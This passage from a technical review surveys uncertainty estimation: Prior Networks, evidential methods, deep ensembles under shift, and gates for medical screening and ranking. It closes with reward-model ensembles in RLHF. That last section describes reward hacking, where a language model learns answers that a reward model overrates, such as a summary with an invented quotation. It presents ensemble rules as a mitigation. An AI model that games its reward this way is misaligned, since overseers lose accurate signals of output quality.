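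The fault may explain a 2018 result in which mutual information did far worse than chance. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to the digits in training and testing, then measured how well the network could tell them from characters of other alphabets. With mutual information as the score, the AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.223. With differential entropy, which measures how evenly the Dirichlet covers all possible lists of probabilities, it stayed at 0.998. The smudged digit has the same pattern, since its stretched-out Dirichlet has more mutual information than the flat one but much lower differential entropy (−1.9 against 0).

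### Detection results from 2018 and 2019

The detection figures in these two papers are dated, since they come from small benchmark images and old networks. In the 2018 tests, a Prior Network distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.908 for the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction.

The extra term did little to help detect the classifier's own mistakes. The Prior Network's plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.924 for the ordinary network, and differential entropy had a lower AUROC, 0.909. A deployer who mainly wants to find wrong answers on familiar images could keep using ordinary confidence.

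The 2019 paper compared both losses with an ensemble of five networks, using mutual information as the score:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Ensemble | Prior Network, old loss | Prior Network, reversed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.895 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 0.932 | 0.916 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.789 | – | 0.848 |
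| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 0.856 | – | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | – | 0.578 |

The Prior Networks trained on outliers and the ensemble did not, so some of their lead may come from the extra data. The bottom row is the most useful one for a deployer. The network in that row trained with TinyImageNet images as outliers, and it could barely tell CIFAR-10 photographs from its own training classes. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the choice of outliers and the classifier's limited accuracy, not to the loss. That explanation is reasonable, but a deployer has to choose outliers before knowing what inputs will arrive.

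### Screening for diabetic eye disease

The same problem arose in a medical study with realistic data. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and screening programmes photograph patients' eyes to decide whom to refer. In *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2021) trained their models on 89,413 images from Singapore's national programme and tested them on retinal images from three other sources.

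Their gate uses two Prior Networks. One decides whether the patient needs a referral and uses everyday photographs as its outliers. If its mutual information is too high, the system discards the image as probably not a retina. The other is a detector whose outliers also include 1,200 retinal images from a public Kaggle collection. If its mutual information is too high, the image goes to a human grader. The system acts on its own prediction only when both scores are low.

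The authors set the detector's threshold so that it would flag 5%, 7% or 10% of test images from the Singapore programme. At the 5% setting it caught 97.7% to 100% of non-retinal images, whereas the entropy of an ordinary classifier caught less than 2%. Images of retinas were harder:

| Source of retinal images | Flagged at 5% setting | Flagged at 10% setting | Referral AUROC before flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
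| Singapore programme | 5% | 10% | 0.929 |
| Kaggle | 90.9% | 93.5% | 0.837 |
| Messidor | 17.1% | 30.8% | 0.910 |
| Mayuri | 21.4% | 34.7% | 0.877 |

The detector was trained on Kaggle images but not on the other two sources. At the 5% setting, it would have accepted about 995 of the 1,200 Messidor images as familiar. An ordinary classifier's entropy did even worse, flagging 2.3% of Messidor and 6.1% of Mayuri images.

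Nandy and colleagues report that the referral AUROC rose after they removed the flagged images, but they show the gain in a chart without stating its size. The outlier training itself raised the AUROC on the three outside sources by about 2 to 3 points out of 100 compared with an ordinary classifier, but made no difference on Singapore images. The test used stored images, so it doesn't show how the system would affect patients or how much work it would create for graders. At a clinic whose images resembled Kaggle's, the system would send nine out of ten to graders.

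The same scores might work better as an alarm for a whole clinic. In a batch of 200 familiar images, the 5% setting should flag about 10, give or take 3. At Messidor's rate, it would flag about 34. That would be strong evidence that the images have changed, even though the per-image gate would still let the other 166 through. The extra flags wouldn't establish that the referrals had become less accurate.

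### Attacks on the uncertainty score

An attacker can also alter an input until its score looks right. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four networks that output Dirichlet distributions: a Prior Network with the reversed loss; an evidential network, a type that Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, which needs no outliers for training; a posterior network, which estimates how densely the training data surround an input; and a network trained to imitate an ensemble.

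Before any attack, the Prior Network was the worst of the four at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, although it was the only one trained on outliers. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.544, while the others scored 0.803 to 0.828. Malinin and Gales had reported 0.982 on the same pair of datasets in 2018. Precision-recall areas depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, so the 0.544 and 0.982 may not be comparable, but the four networks were compared on the same test.

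The attack then made tiny changes to the house-number images to lower the differential entropy without changing the content. The scores of all four networks dropped to between 0.195 and 0.346. Changing the familiar images to make them look unfamiliar lowered the scores similarly.

Training on attacked images didn't solve the problem. In one test, Kopetzki and colleagues measured the share of images that a network correctly sorted as familiar or unfamiliar and provably would still sort correctly after small changes to the image. For the Prior Network, this was 83.2% of familiar images and 3.7% of unfamiliar ones. After training on attacks against the uncertainty score, the figures were 1.1% and 99.2%, so the failures had moved from mostly unfamiliar images to mostly familiar ones.

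Malinin and Gales got a more encouraging result in 2019 by using adversarial images as the outliers. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew the defence then needed far more computing steps to change the prediction and escape detection, though the improvement on CIFAR-100 was modest. How much these attacks matter depends on whether somebody has a reason to tamper with the inputs, as a fraudster does but a patient having a retinal photograph usually doesn't.

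### Whether the width measures ignorance

A more basic objection is that the width of the Dirichlet doesn't depend on how much the network has learned. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, showed that the losses of Prior Networks, posterior networks and several relatives are versions of one objective. They then worked out the ideal output under that objective. With the reversed divergence, a flat prior and no outliers, it is a Dirichlet with parameters

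α_c = 1 + ν P(y = c | x)

where ν is a sharpness setting that the user chooses. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula.

The reader opened two of the three houseboat articles. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would have parameters (3, 2), which put her chance of opening the next one at 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20. A network with ν = 100 that fits her clicks exactly would have (67.7, 34.3), or 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If she had opened 2,000 out of 3,000, the Bayesian's standard deviation would be below 0.01, but the network's would still be 0.05. The network's standard deviation is therefore much too small after three articles and too large after 3,000.

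Some of these losses can be written as a data-fitting term plus a penalty that pulls the Dirichlet toward the prior, and ν is then one divided by the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the ideal output shrinks to a single point, as Bengs et al. and Jürgens et al. had proved for evidential losses. Either way, the user's setting determines the width. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert et al. (2024) argue that a faithful method should estimate a suitable reference distribution, and they find in theory and in experiments that evidential networks do not.

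These networks can detect outliers well even if this objection holds. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detection only requires ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that the networks are really outlier detectors, and that when they do well, they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. A threshold tuned on local data can therefore still be useful, but a deployer shouldn't read the parameters as counts of evidence or expect the score to fall as more data come in.

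### Replies, and the dispute in 2026

Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, were an attempt to base the counts on the training data. The network compresses each input to a short list of features, and a density model estimates how common those features are in each class. The Dirichlet parameter for a class is 1 plus the product of the number of training examples in the class and the density at that point. Suppose there are 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, and the density at a new image is 0.018 among cats and 0.002 among dogs. The parameters are then (91, 11). Far from the training data, both densities approach zero, so the parameters approach (1, 1). Training doesn't require outliers.

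The posterior network doesn't depend on chosen outliers, and there is some evidence that this helps. On a set of motor-sensor readings, Kopetzki and colleagues measured an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.745 for the posterior network and 0.323 for the Prior Network. But the posterior network was just as vulnerable to small attacks. Its formula includes the number of examples, but its training loss has the same fixed target as the others, so training pushes the counts toward a total that the user has set.

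Another reply accepts the theory but keeps the method for its uncertainty rankings. For example, *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, a 2026 paper on search clicks, accepts the proofs and treats evidential learning as a heuristic. It adds a penalty and stops training early to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. The method also remains in software such as *probly* (2026), a toolkit that scores epistemic uncertainty as the number of classes divided by α₀. That gives 0.01 for parameters (100, 100) and 1 for (1, 1).

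Most other recent papers agree with the critics. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) reports a general conclusion that evidential learning is unsuitable for properly quantifying epistemic uncertainty. It is less critical of density-based methods, which it says lack a theoretical justification but rank predictions coherently. It also notes that there are few principled ways to check whether estimates of epistemic uncertainty are right, and proposes a test called epistemic calibration. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) objects to the Dirichlet distribution itself, because the spread of predictions from real deep networks rarely has that shape. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) agrees that the existing methods lack principled foundations, but its alternative, which is based on possibility theory, still uses a Dirichlet.

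Users and critics now mostly agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether a good ranking is enough. That depends on the decision being made. A ranking is enough to send the strangest 5% of images to a grader, but deciding whether 300 more images would make a classifier safe to use requires an estimate that responds to the amount of data.

Shen and colleagues recommend accounting for uncertainty in the network's parameters, which a point estimate ignores. They train several networks on resampled versions of the data, then train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This improved results on practical tasks, but the deployer still has to train several networks.

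## Ensemble disagreement on shifted data

A deep ensemble is the usual way to train several networks and compare them. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed it in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as an easier alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The engineer trains each network separately on the same data with the same architecture, but with its own random starting weights and random data order. The training loss, such as log loss, rewards accurate probabilities. The engineer then averages the networks' probabilities to make a prediction. They suggest five networks as a default.

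Suppose five news-ranking models estimate the probability that a reader opens an article. For an article on houseboats, their estimates are 0.35, 0.50, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.82. For an article on terraced houses, they are 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62. Both sets average 0.60, but the standard deviation is 0.16 for the houseboat article and 0.01 for the terraced house article.

When the outcome is a quantity, each network predicts a mean and a variance. The total variance is the average of the members' variances, which represents noise, plus the variance of their means, which represents disagreement. If two networks predict returns of 2% and 4% for the same stock, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the noise term is 100 and the disagreement term is 1, so disagreement is only about 1% of the total even though one forecast is double the other.

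Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, can substitute for an ensemble and takes less compute because it needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time, so repeated passes give different answers, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. However, the "members" of this ensemble share nearly all their weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also doubted that the spread should be interpreted as a Bayesian posterior, because a posterior must depend on the data and engineers often fix the dropout rate without looking at the data.

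### Why members differ, and what they share

A neural network's loss has many minima, and networks trained from different starting weights end up in different ones. Training fits every member of an ensemble to the observed outcomes, but their predictions should disagree more far from the training data, where no outcomes constrain them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues illustrated this with networks trained on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. Combining the networks improved the uncertainty estimates, and the improvement was largest far from those points.

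Random starting weights can make ensemble members disagree only if the training loss has several minima. An ordinary logistic regression has one, so five copies trained to completion on the same clicks would be identical. They would agree even about houseboats, for which they have only three clicks. For models of this kind, the engineer can instead train each member on a random resample of the data. However, a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" reports that resampling made its neural networks worse.

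Ensemble members share a training set and an architecture, so they make many of the same mistakes even when they differ. Expected squared error is the sum of noise, variance and squared bias. Variance is how much predictions would change if the engineer repeated the whole training process on fresh data, and bias is the error that would remain after averaging those predictions. Suppose an article on doll's houses uses the same words as articles on ordinary homes. Five rankers might all put the chance that the reader opens it near 0.80 when the true chance is 0.05. Their disagreement would be small because they all made the same mistake.

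*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jiménez et al. (2026), who retrained models on many datasets from a known synthetic process. The usual methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty captured only part of the variance and none of the bias.

Sharing weights makes the problem worse. BatchEnsemble saves memory by having ensemble members share most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that disagreement between these members stayed near zero on ordinary, distorted and unfamiliar images.

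### Calibration under increasing shift

In 2019, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*). They trained networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. They then tested the networks on 80 distorted versions of the test images, using 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. The distortions did not change the correct labels.

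Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If the answers given with 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.20.

The study also covers advertising data from the company Criteo, where the model predicts clicks. The shift comes from replacing categories in the input with random ones. The table gives calibration errors across the shifted test sets.

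| Data | Statistic | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Criteo | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

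Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence by a single factor fitted on clean data, worked well on clean images but much less well on heavily distorted ones. The ensemble had the lowest upper quartile on both image datasets. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no such improvement, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks was enough to get most of the benefit.

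On the Criteo data, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, although it had a better Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities (a median of 0.366 against 0.385). The type of shift may explain the difference. The network sorts categories into a fixed number of buckets, so a random replacement often looks like another familiar category. Unlike a blurred photograph, an advertisement with the wrong category looks ordinary, but it no longer means the same thing. This makes the Criteo test closer to concept shift.

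Every method became less reliable as the shift grew. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture of sequences from those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. Even for the best method, predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

Recent results are similar. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard but notes that their advantage shrinks when their members are well calibrated. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, a deep ensemble had the best calibration of the methods tested, yet on the most distorted CIFAR-10 images its accuracy was 57.5% and its calibration error was 0.206. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models on images with simulated cloud. One model's calibration error was still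 about 0.40 after temperature scaling, and ensembles removed only part of the error. Each ensemble consisted of several small classifiers on top of a large pretrained model, so its members probably shared most of the errors in that model's features.

### Telling noise from ignorance

A model can be well calibrated without separate estimates of noise and epistemic uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether existing methods can estimate the two separately. They implemented 19 methods and compared them on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

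Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, so the entropy decomposition can split their uncertainty into average member entropy, which estimates noise, and mutual information, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. Images with a high noise estimate nearly always had a high epistemic estimate too, so the epistemic estimate would give a gate little additional information.

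Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. The paper puts this unavoidable part at no more than 0.45 and attributes the rest to the decomposition. Two unrelated scores, the entropy of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis score, worked better and had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. It was best at detecting distorted images and carried no information about how much human annotators disagreed over the label. But it had been tuned on the same distortions at the same intensity, and its lead disappeared one intensity level higher.

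The benchmark also tested whether uncertainty scores still separate right answers from wrong ones as images become more distorted. On ImageNet, the AUROC stayed almost constant while accuracy fell from 78.5% to below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 the AUROC fell along with accuracy. The methods ranked very differently on the two datasets in nine of the 13 tasks.

AUROC can stay constant while the deployer acts on many more mistakes. Suppose a gate passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whatever the distortion. At 78.5% accuracy, 92% of the answers it passes are right. At 25% accuracy, only half are, even though the gate sorts individual images as well as before. The deployer needs to check the whole stream of images to notice the change.

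### Four tasks that call for four scores

The 2026 software library *probly* includes one of the newest benchmarks of these methods. It covers abstention, detection of unfamiliar inputs and active learning, in which the model chooses which examples people should label next. Paplhám and colleagues report that the best method again changes with the task. In their own July 2026 study, which builds on *probly*, they explain why this should be expected.

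Regret is the loss a model incurs beyond that of the best possible predictor. For a Bayesian model, common epistemic scores are estimates of regret. Mutual information is the expected regret under log loss, and the posterior variance of the predicted mean is the expected regret under squared loss. Benchmarks rarely measure regret, because measuring it requires the true probability of each outcome. They test epistemic scores on other tasks, where the ideal score differs from regret.

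On a hypothetical news page, a ranker predicts a click probability of q when the true probability is p. Under squared loss, its total risk is the sum of the noise, p(1 − p), and the regret, (q − p)².

| Article | Predicted | True | Share of page | Noise | Regret | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 58% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Houseboat | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
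| Mortgage advice | 0.80 | 0.90 | 40% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Lighthouse, new topic | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

- Abstaining to minimise total loss means dropping the flat, which has the highest risk even though the ranker's probability is exactly right.
- Abstaining to minimise regret means dropping the houseboat.
- A detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag the lighthouse. The ideal score for this task is the ratio of an input's probability among unfamiliar inputs to its probability among familiar ones, which has nothing to do with whether the prediction is good.
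- Active learning should ask about mortgages. The ideal score is the expected fall in error over the whole page after retraining. If one extra click closes the same fraction of the gap for each topic, mortgages offer over four times the benefit of houseboats because they fill so much more of the page.

The authors then ranked 14 methods on each task, using image collections in which several people had labelled every picture. They treated the distribution of those labels as the true probabilities. The figures are rank correlations between the orderings of the methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

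| Tasks compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC collections (median) | APPA-REAL faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and unfamiliar inputs | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and ordinary abstention | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Where a result has two numbers, the first is for unfamiliar images that resemble the training set and the second is for very different ones. Repeating the regret test with another random seed gave correlations of 0.93, 0.71 and 0.92, so chance does not explain the low figures. In active learning on the DCIC collections, even using the true regret to choose which images to label did about as well as random choice, or worse.

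Paplhám and colleagues propose that researchers name the decision an estimate is meant to support and test it on that decision. For gates they suggest measuring the regret on accepted inputs at every acceptance rate. They also consider a deployer who wants to limit both total risk and regret, and prove that the ideal gate thresholds a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) × noise + λ × regret, with λ between ½ and 1

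At λ = ½ this is ordinary abstention, and at λ = 1 only regret counts. The "Pareto gap" measures how close a method can get to the ideal trade-offs by weighting its own two estimates. A score of 0 is ideal, and 1 is random.

This is one of the few tests of whether two estimates make a better gate than one, and the results are discouraging. On most of the collections, total risk and regret ranked the images in nearly the same order, so a single score is almost enough. The rankings clearly differed on two collections, Pig and Treeversity#6, but the best weighted sum had a gap only 4% and 9% smaller, respectively, than the best single estimate.

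The study also weakens the case against the entropy decomposition. The true noise and true regret on CIFAR-10H had a correlation of 0.87, so a high correlation between the decomposition's two estimates may be accurate. Mucsányi and colleagues had treated such a correlation as a failure.

The proposed test needs many labels per input, which few deployers have. Even with 50 annotators, an estimated probability near one half has a standard error of 0.07, because the labels are only a sample. More importantly for a deployer, the test measures regret on data from the original regime, so a good result doesn't show that a method would detect a regime change.

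### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues reached a similar position from decision theory. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects after choosing the best action given current beliefs. With squared loss, this is the variance, and with log loss, it is the entropy. Two people with the same model but different decisions to make may therefore need different measures. The reducible part is how much the expected loss would fall with more data.

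In the news portal example, a larger disagreement can matter less to the decision than a smaller one. With the same payoffs as before (+1 for a hit, −1 for a miss and 0 for the editor's page), suppose half the ensemble puts the chance of a hit at 0.9 and half at 0.6. The mutual information is 0.09 bits, but the portal should use the ranker whichever half is right, so resolving the disagreement would not raise the expected payoff. Now suppose the halves put the chance at 0.6 and 0.4. The mutual information is only 0.03 bits, but the portal should use the ranker if the first half is right and the editor's page if the second is. Finding out which half is right would raise the expected payoff from 0 to 0.1.

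The definition relies on the model's beliefs, and as the paper points out, an action can be best under those beliefs and still do badly in reality. After the reader buys a house, the ranker's regret jumps, but its expected regret stays the same because the ranker calculates it from the old clicks. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes adding a bias term that compares the model with an outside reference. The term would cover errors that all ensemble members share, but only if the deployer has such a reference.

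### A learned rule for rejecting medical scans

Most gates apply a fixed threshold to one score. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, AAAI 2026) instead trains a small network to decide which medical images an ensemble of three or five models should pass to a doctor. For each image in a validation set, the network receives two numbers about the ensemble's prediction and learns to predict whether that prediction is wrong. The hospital then sets goals for accuracy and rejection rate, and the system chooses the threshold that comes closest to meeting them.

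The main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, the error rate on accepted images averaged over all possible acceptance rates. Across 12 datasets, the learned gate reduced this area by an average of 68.2% compared with a standard confidence threshold. With five ensemble members, the area fell from 0.0221 to 0.0043 on one set of brain haemorrhage scans and from 0.0009 to 0.0008 on a set of COVID-19 X-rays.

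Nguyen Hong and colleagues attribute the gain partly to disagreement between members, but the gate's only inputs are the highest class probability in the averaged prediction and the entropy of that average. These inputs are the same whether all members give 0.5 or half give 0.9 and half give 0.1. With two classes, the highest probability determines the entropy, so the second input adds nothing. A gate that always rejected the less confident image first would then have the same curve as a plain threshold on the same average. Any gain on a two-class task must come from rejecting some more confident images first, or from differences in how the two systems average and adjust their predictions.

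Some of the test sets were also very small. For one set of head scans, the published percentages are consistent with 30 test images and three mistakes by the five-member ensemble. The standard threshold rejected five images and the learned gate rejected two, and each caught one mistake. The learned gate saved doctors three reviews, which is useful but weak evidence that it is safer. The paper acknowledges that a shift in the data could harm the gate's performance, because the gate learns which predictions to trust from old validation images.

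### Moving uncertain search results down

A ranker can respond to uncertainty less drastically by lowering an item's position. Penha and Hauff (2021), in *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models*, tested this on rankers built from BERT, a language model from 2018. Given an online conversation and ten possible replies, the ranker had to put the real reply first. They used either an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout to get several scores per reply, and ranked by

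mean − b × variance − 2b × (sum of covariances with other replies)

where b sets the aversion to risk. Leaving out the covariances and setting b = 1, a reply with mean 0.70 and variance 0.04 scores 0.66. It falls below a reply with mean 0.68 and variance 0.01, which scores 0.67. The authors chose b on validation data.

In training, they had used keyword search to find the wrong replies. For some tests they changed this "negative sampling" and picked wrong replies at random or by similarity of meaning. In others they kept the method and tested the ranker on the same or a different conversation dataset. The average change in how often the right reply came first was:

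| Test condition | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword negatives, same or different dataset | +0.2% | 0.0% |
| Changed negative sampling | +4.8% | +4.5% |

Individual results under changed sampling ranged from a loss of 7.6% to a gain of 17.2%. The largest gain came where the ordinary ranker put the right reply first only 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A relative gain of 17% raises that to about 21%. Risk-aware ranking helped most where the ranker was close to useless, and a deployer in that setting might do better to switch the ranker off.

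The variances were more useful for deciding whether to answer. Penha and Hauff removed the real reply from half of the cases and used a classifier to detect which cases had no good answer left. Giving the classifier the variances as well as the mean scores improved its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 33%. The classifier accepts or rejects a whole list of results, but it was trained on labelled examples of both cases.

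### Disagreement under covariate shift and concept shift

The benchmarks mostly change the inputs but not the correct answer for a given input. Disagreement then measures how loosely the training data determine the prediction for a new input. The example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, with training inputs clustered at −2 and 2, illustrates each kind of shift. Suppose two ensemble members have learned that positive inputs get label 1, but with curves of different steepness. At an input of 2, one gives label 1 a probability of 0.98 and the other more than 0.999, and their mutual information is 0.008 bits.

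Under covariate shift, the clusters move to −1 and 1. At an input of 1, the members' probabilities are 0.88 and 0.98. Their disagreement, measured by mutual information, quadruples to 0.032 bits, although the rule still holds and both members still choose the right label.

Under concept shift, the inputs stay at −2 and 2 but the labels change, so half of the members' answers are now wrong. The mutual information is still 0.008 bits, because neither the inputs nor the networks have changed. If the engineer trained a new member on outcomes from after the change, it would disagree with the others, but those outcomes would already have revealed the errors. A gate with a threshold of 0.02 bits would stop the model in the first case, when it is still right, and let it run in the second.

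## Ensembles of reward models in language-model training

In the last section's benchmarks, the shift came from outside the model, for example when researchers blurred the photographs. When developers train a language model against a reward model, the training itself causes a shift by changing the answers that the reward model scores.

A reward model is a learned ranker of answers. Its training data are comparisons in which a person, or another model, has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

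P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance.

The policy is the language model that writes the answers. The simplest way to improve its output is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score from the reward model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the policy from changing too much, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one.

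Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the policy writes 64 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 2.3 points on average. RLHF also trains the policy to write overrated answers. The reward model's scores keep rising, but after a while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

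Under the definitions used here, this is covariate shift, because people's preferences haven't changed but the reward model now has to score answers unlike the ones it was trained on. The problem is therefore still parameter uncertainty, but the optimiser searches for inputs where the parameters are wrong, which a blurred lens does not do.

### Three rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores R₁ to R_k of an ensemble into one reward:

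- Mean: the average of the scores.
- Worst member: the lowest score.
- Variance penalty: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where the user chooses λ.

Suppose the news portal trains a language model to summarise articles and has five reward models, each fitted to editors' comparisons. With λ = 0.5, three summaries of one article might score as follows:

| Summary | Five scores | Mean | Worst member | Variance penalty |
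|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively, with an invented quotation | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain, with one detail missing | 2.5, 2.5, 2, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.85 |
| Headline repeated | 1.2 from all five | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The mean rule selects the invented quotation because the four members that score it too highly outweigh the one that doesn't. The worst-member rule selects the repeated headline because no member gives it a low score, even though no editor would want it. The variance penalty selects the plain summary.

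Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

reward = −β ln(average of e^(−Rᵢ/β))

Here β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean score, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score in the ensemble. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula gives exactly the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). At β = 1, the three summaries get 0.58, 1.83 and 1.2, so the plain one scores highest again.

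The variance penalty can produce a result below every member's score when the scores don't follow a bell curve. At β = 0.25, λ is 2 and the invented quotation gets −5, although its lowest score from any member is −1. The exact formula gives −0.6 and can never fall below the lowest score. But the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, so Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles. Even so, the variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%.

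The formula is cautious because it assumes an adversary who can make the reward distribution worse, subject to a penalty. This resembles the portfolio rule under which each choice is judged by its least favourable returns. Without the adversary, a standard Bayesian reading of RLHF gives a formula with the opposite signs, so disagreement raises an answer's reward. Caution is therefore an extra assumption, which is reasonable when optimisation tends to find errors in the reward models. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test which value of β works best.

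All these rules need the members' scores to share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. If one model scores two summaries 5 and 3 and another scores them 1 and −1, both predict the same preference, yet the variance between the models is 4 for each summary. The worst-member rule would follow the second model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

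### Two experiments from 2023

The reward models in both experiments were small by current standards. Coste and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble normally had five members, which started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

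In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules beat the average single reward model. They improved the gold model's score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, though percentages are hard to interpret for a score with no natural zero. With noisy labels, the mean rule eventually overoptimised, but the two cautious rules did not.

In RLHF, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. When the labels were noisy, the variance between ensemble members grew by about 2.5 times during training under the mean rule, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. The variance penalty evidently kept the policy away from answers on which the members disagreed.

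The gold model both labelled the training data and judged the results, so mistakes that come from human comparisons couldn't appear in the experiment. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations. The third task was writing factually consistent news summaries.

They also pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, with different random seeds, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A "fine-tune ensemble" had five members from one pretrained model, and a "pretrain ensemble" had one from each of the five pretrained models.

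On familiar data, the 25 models performed almost identically. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy in judging Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between models. But when two models each scored 64 summaries, they gave the highest score to the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they didn't. Models with the same pretraining also overrated each other's top choices. On average, a model scored its own top choice 2.2 points above a random summary. Models with the same pretraining scored that choice 2.0 points above a random summary, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.7 points above.

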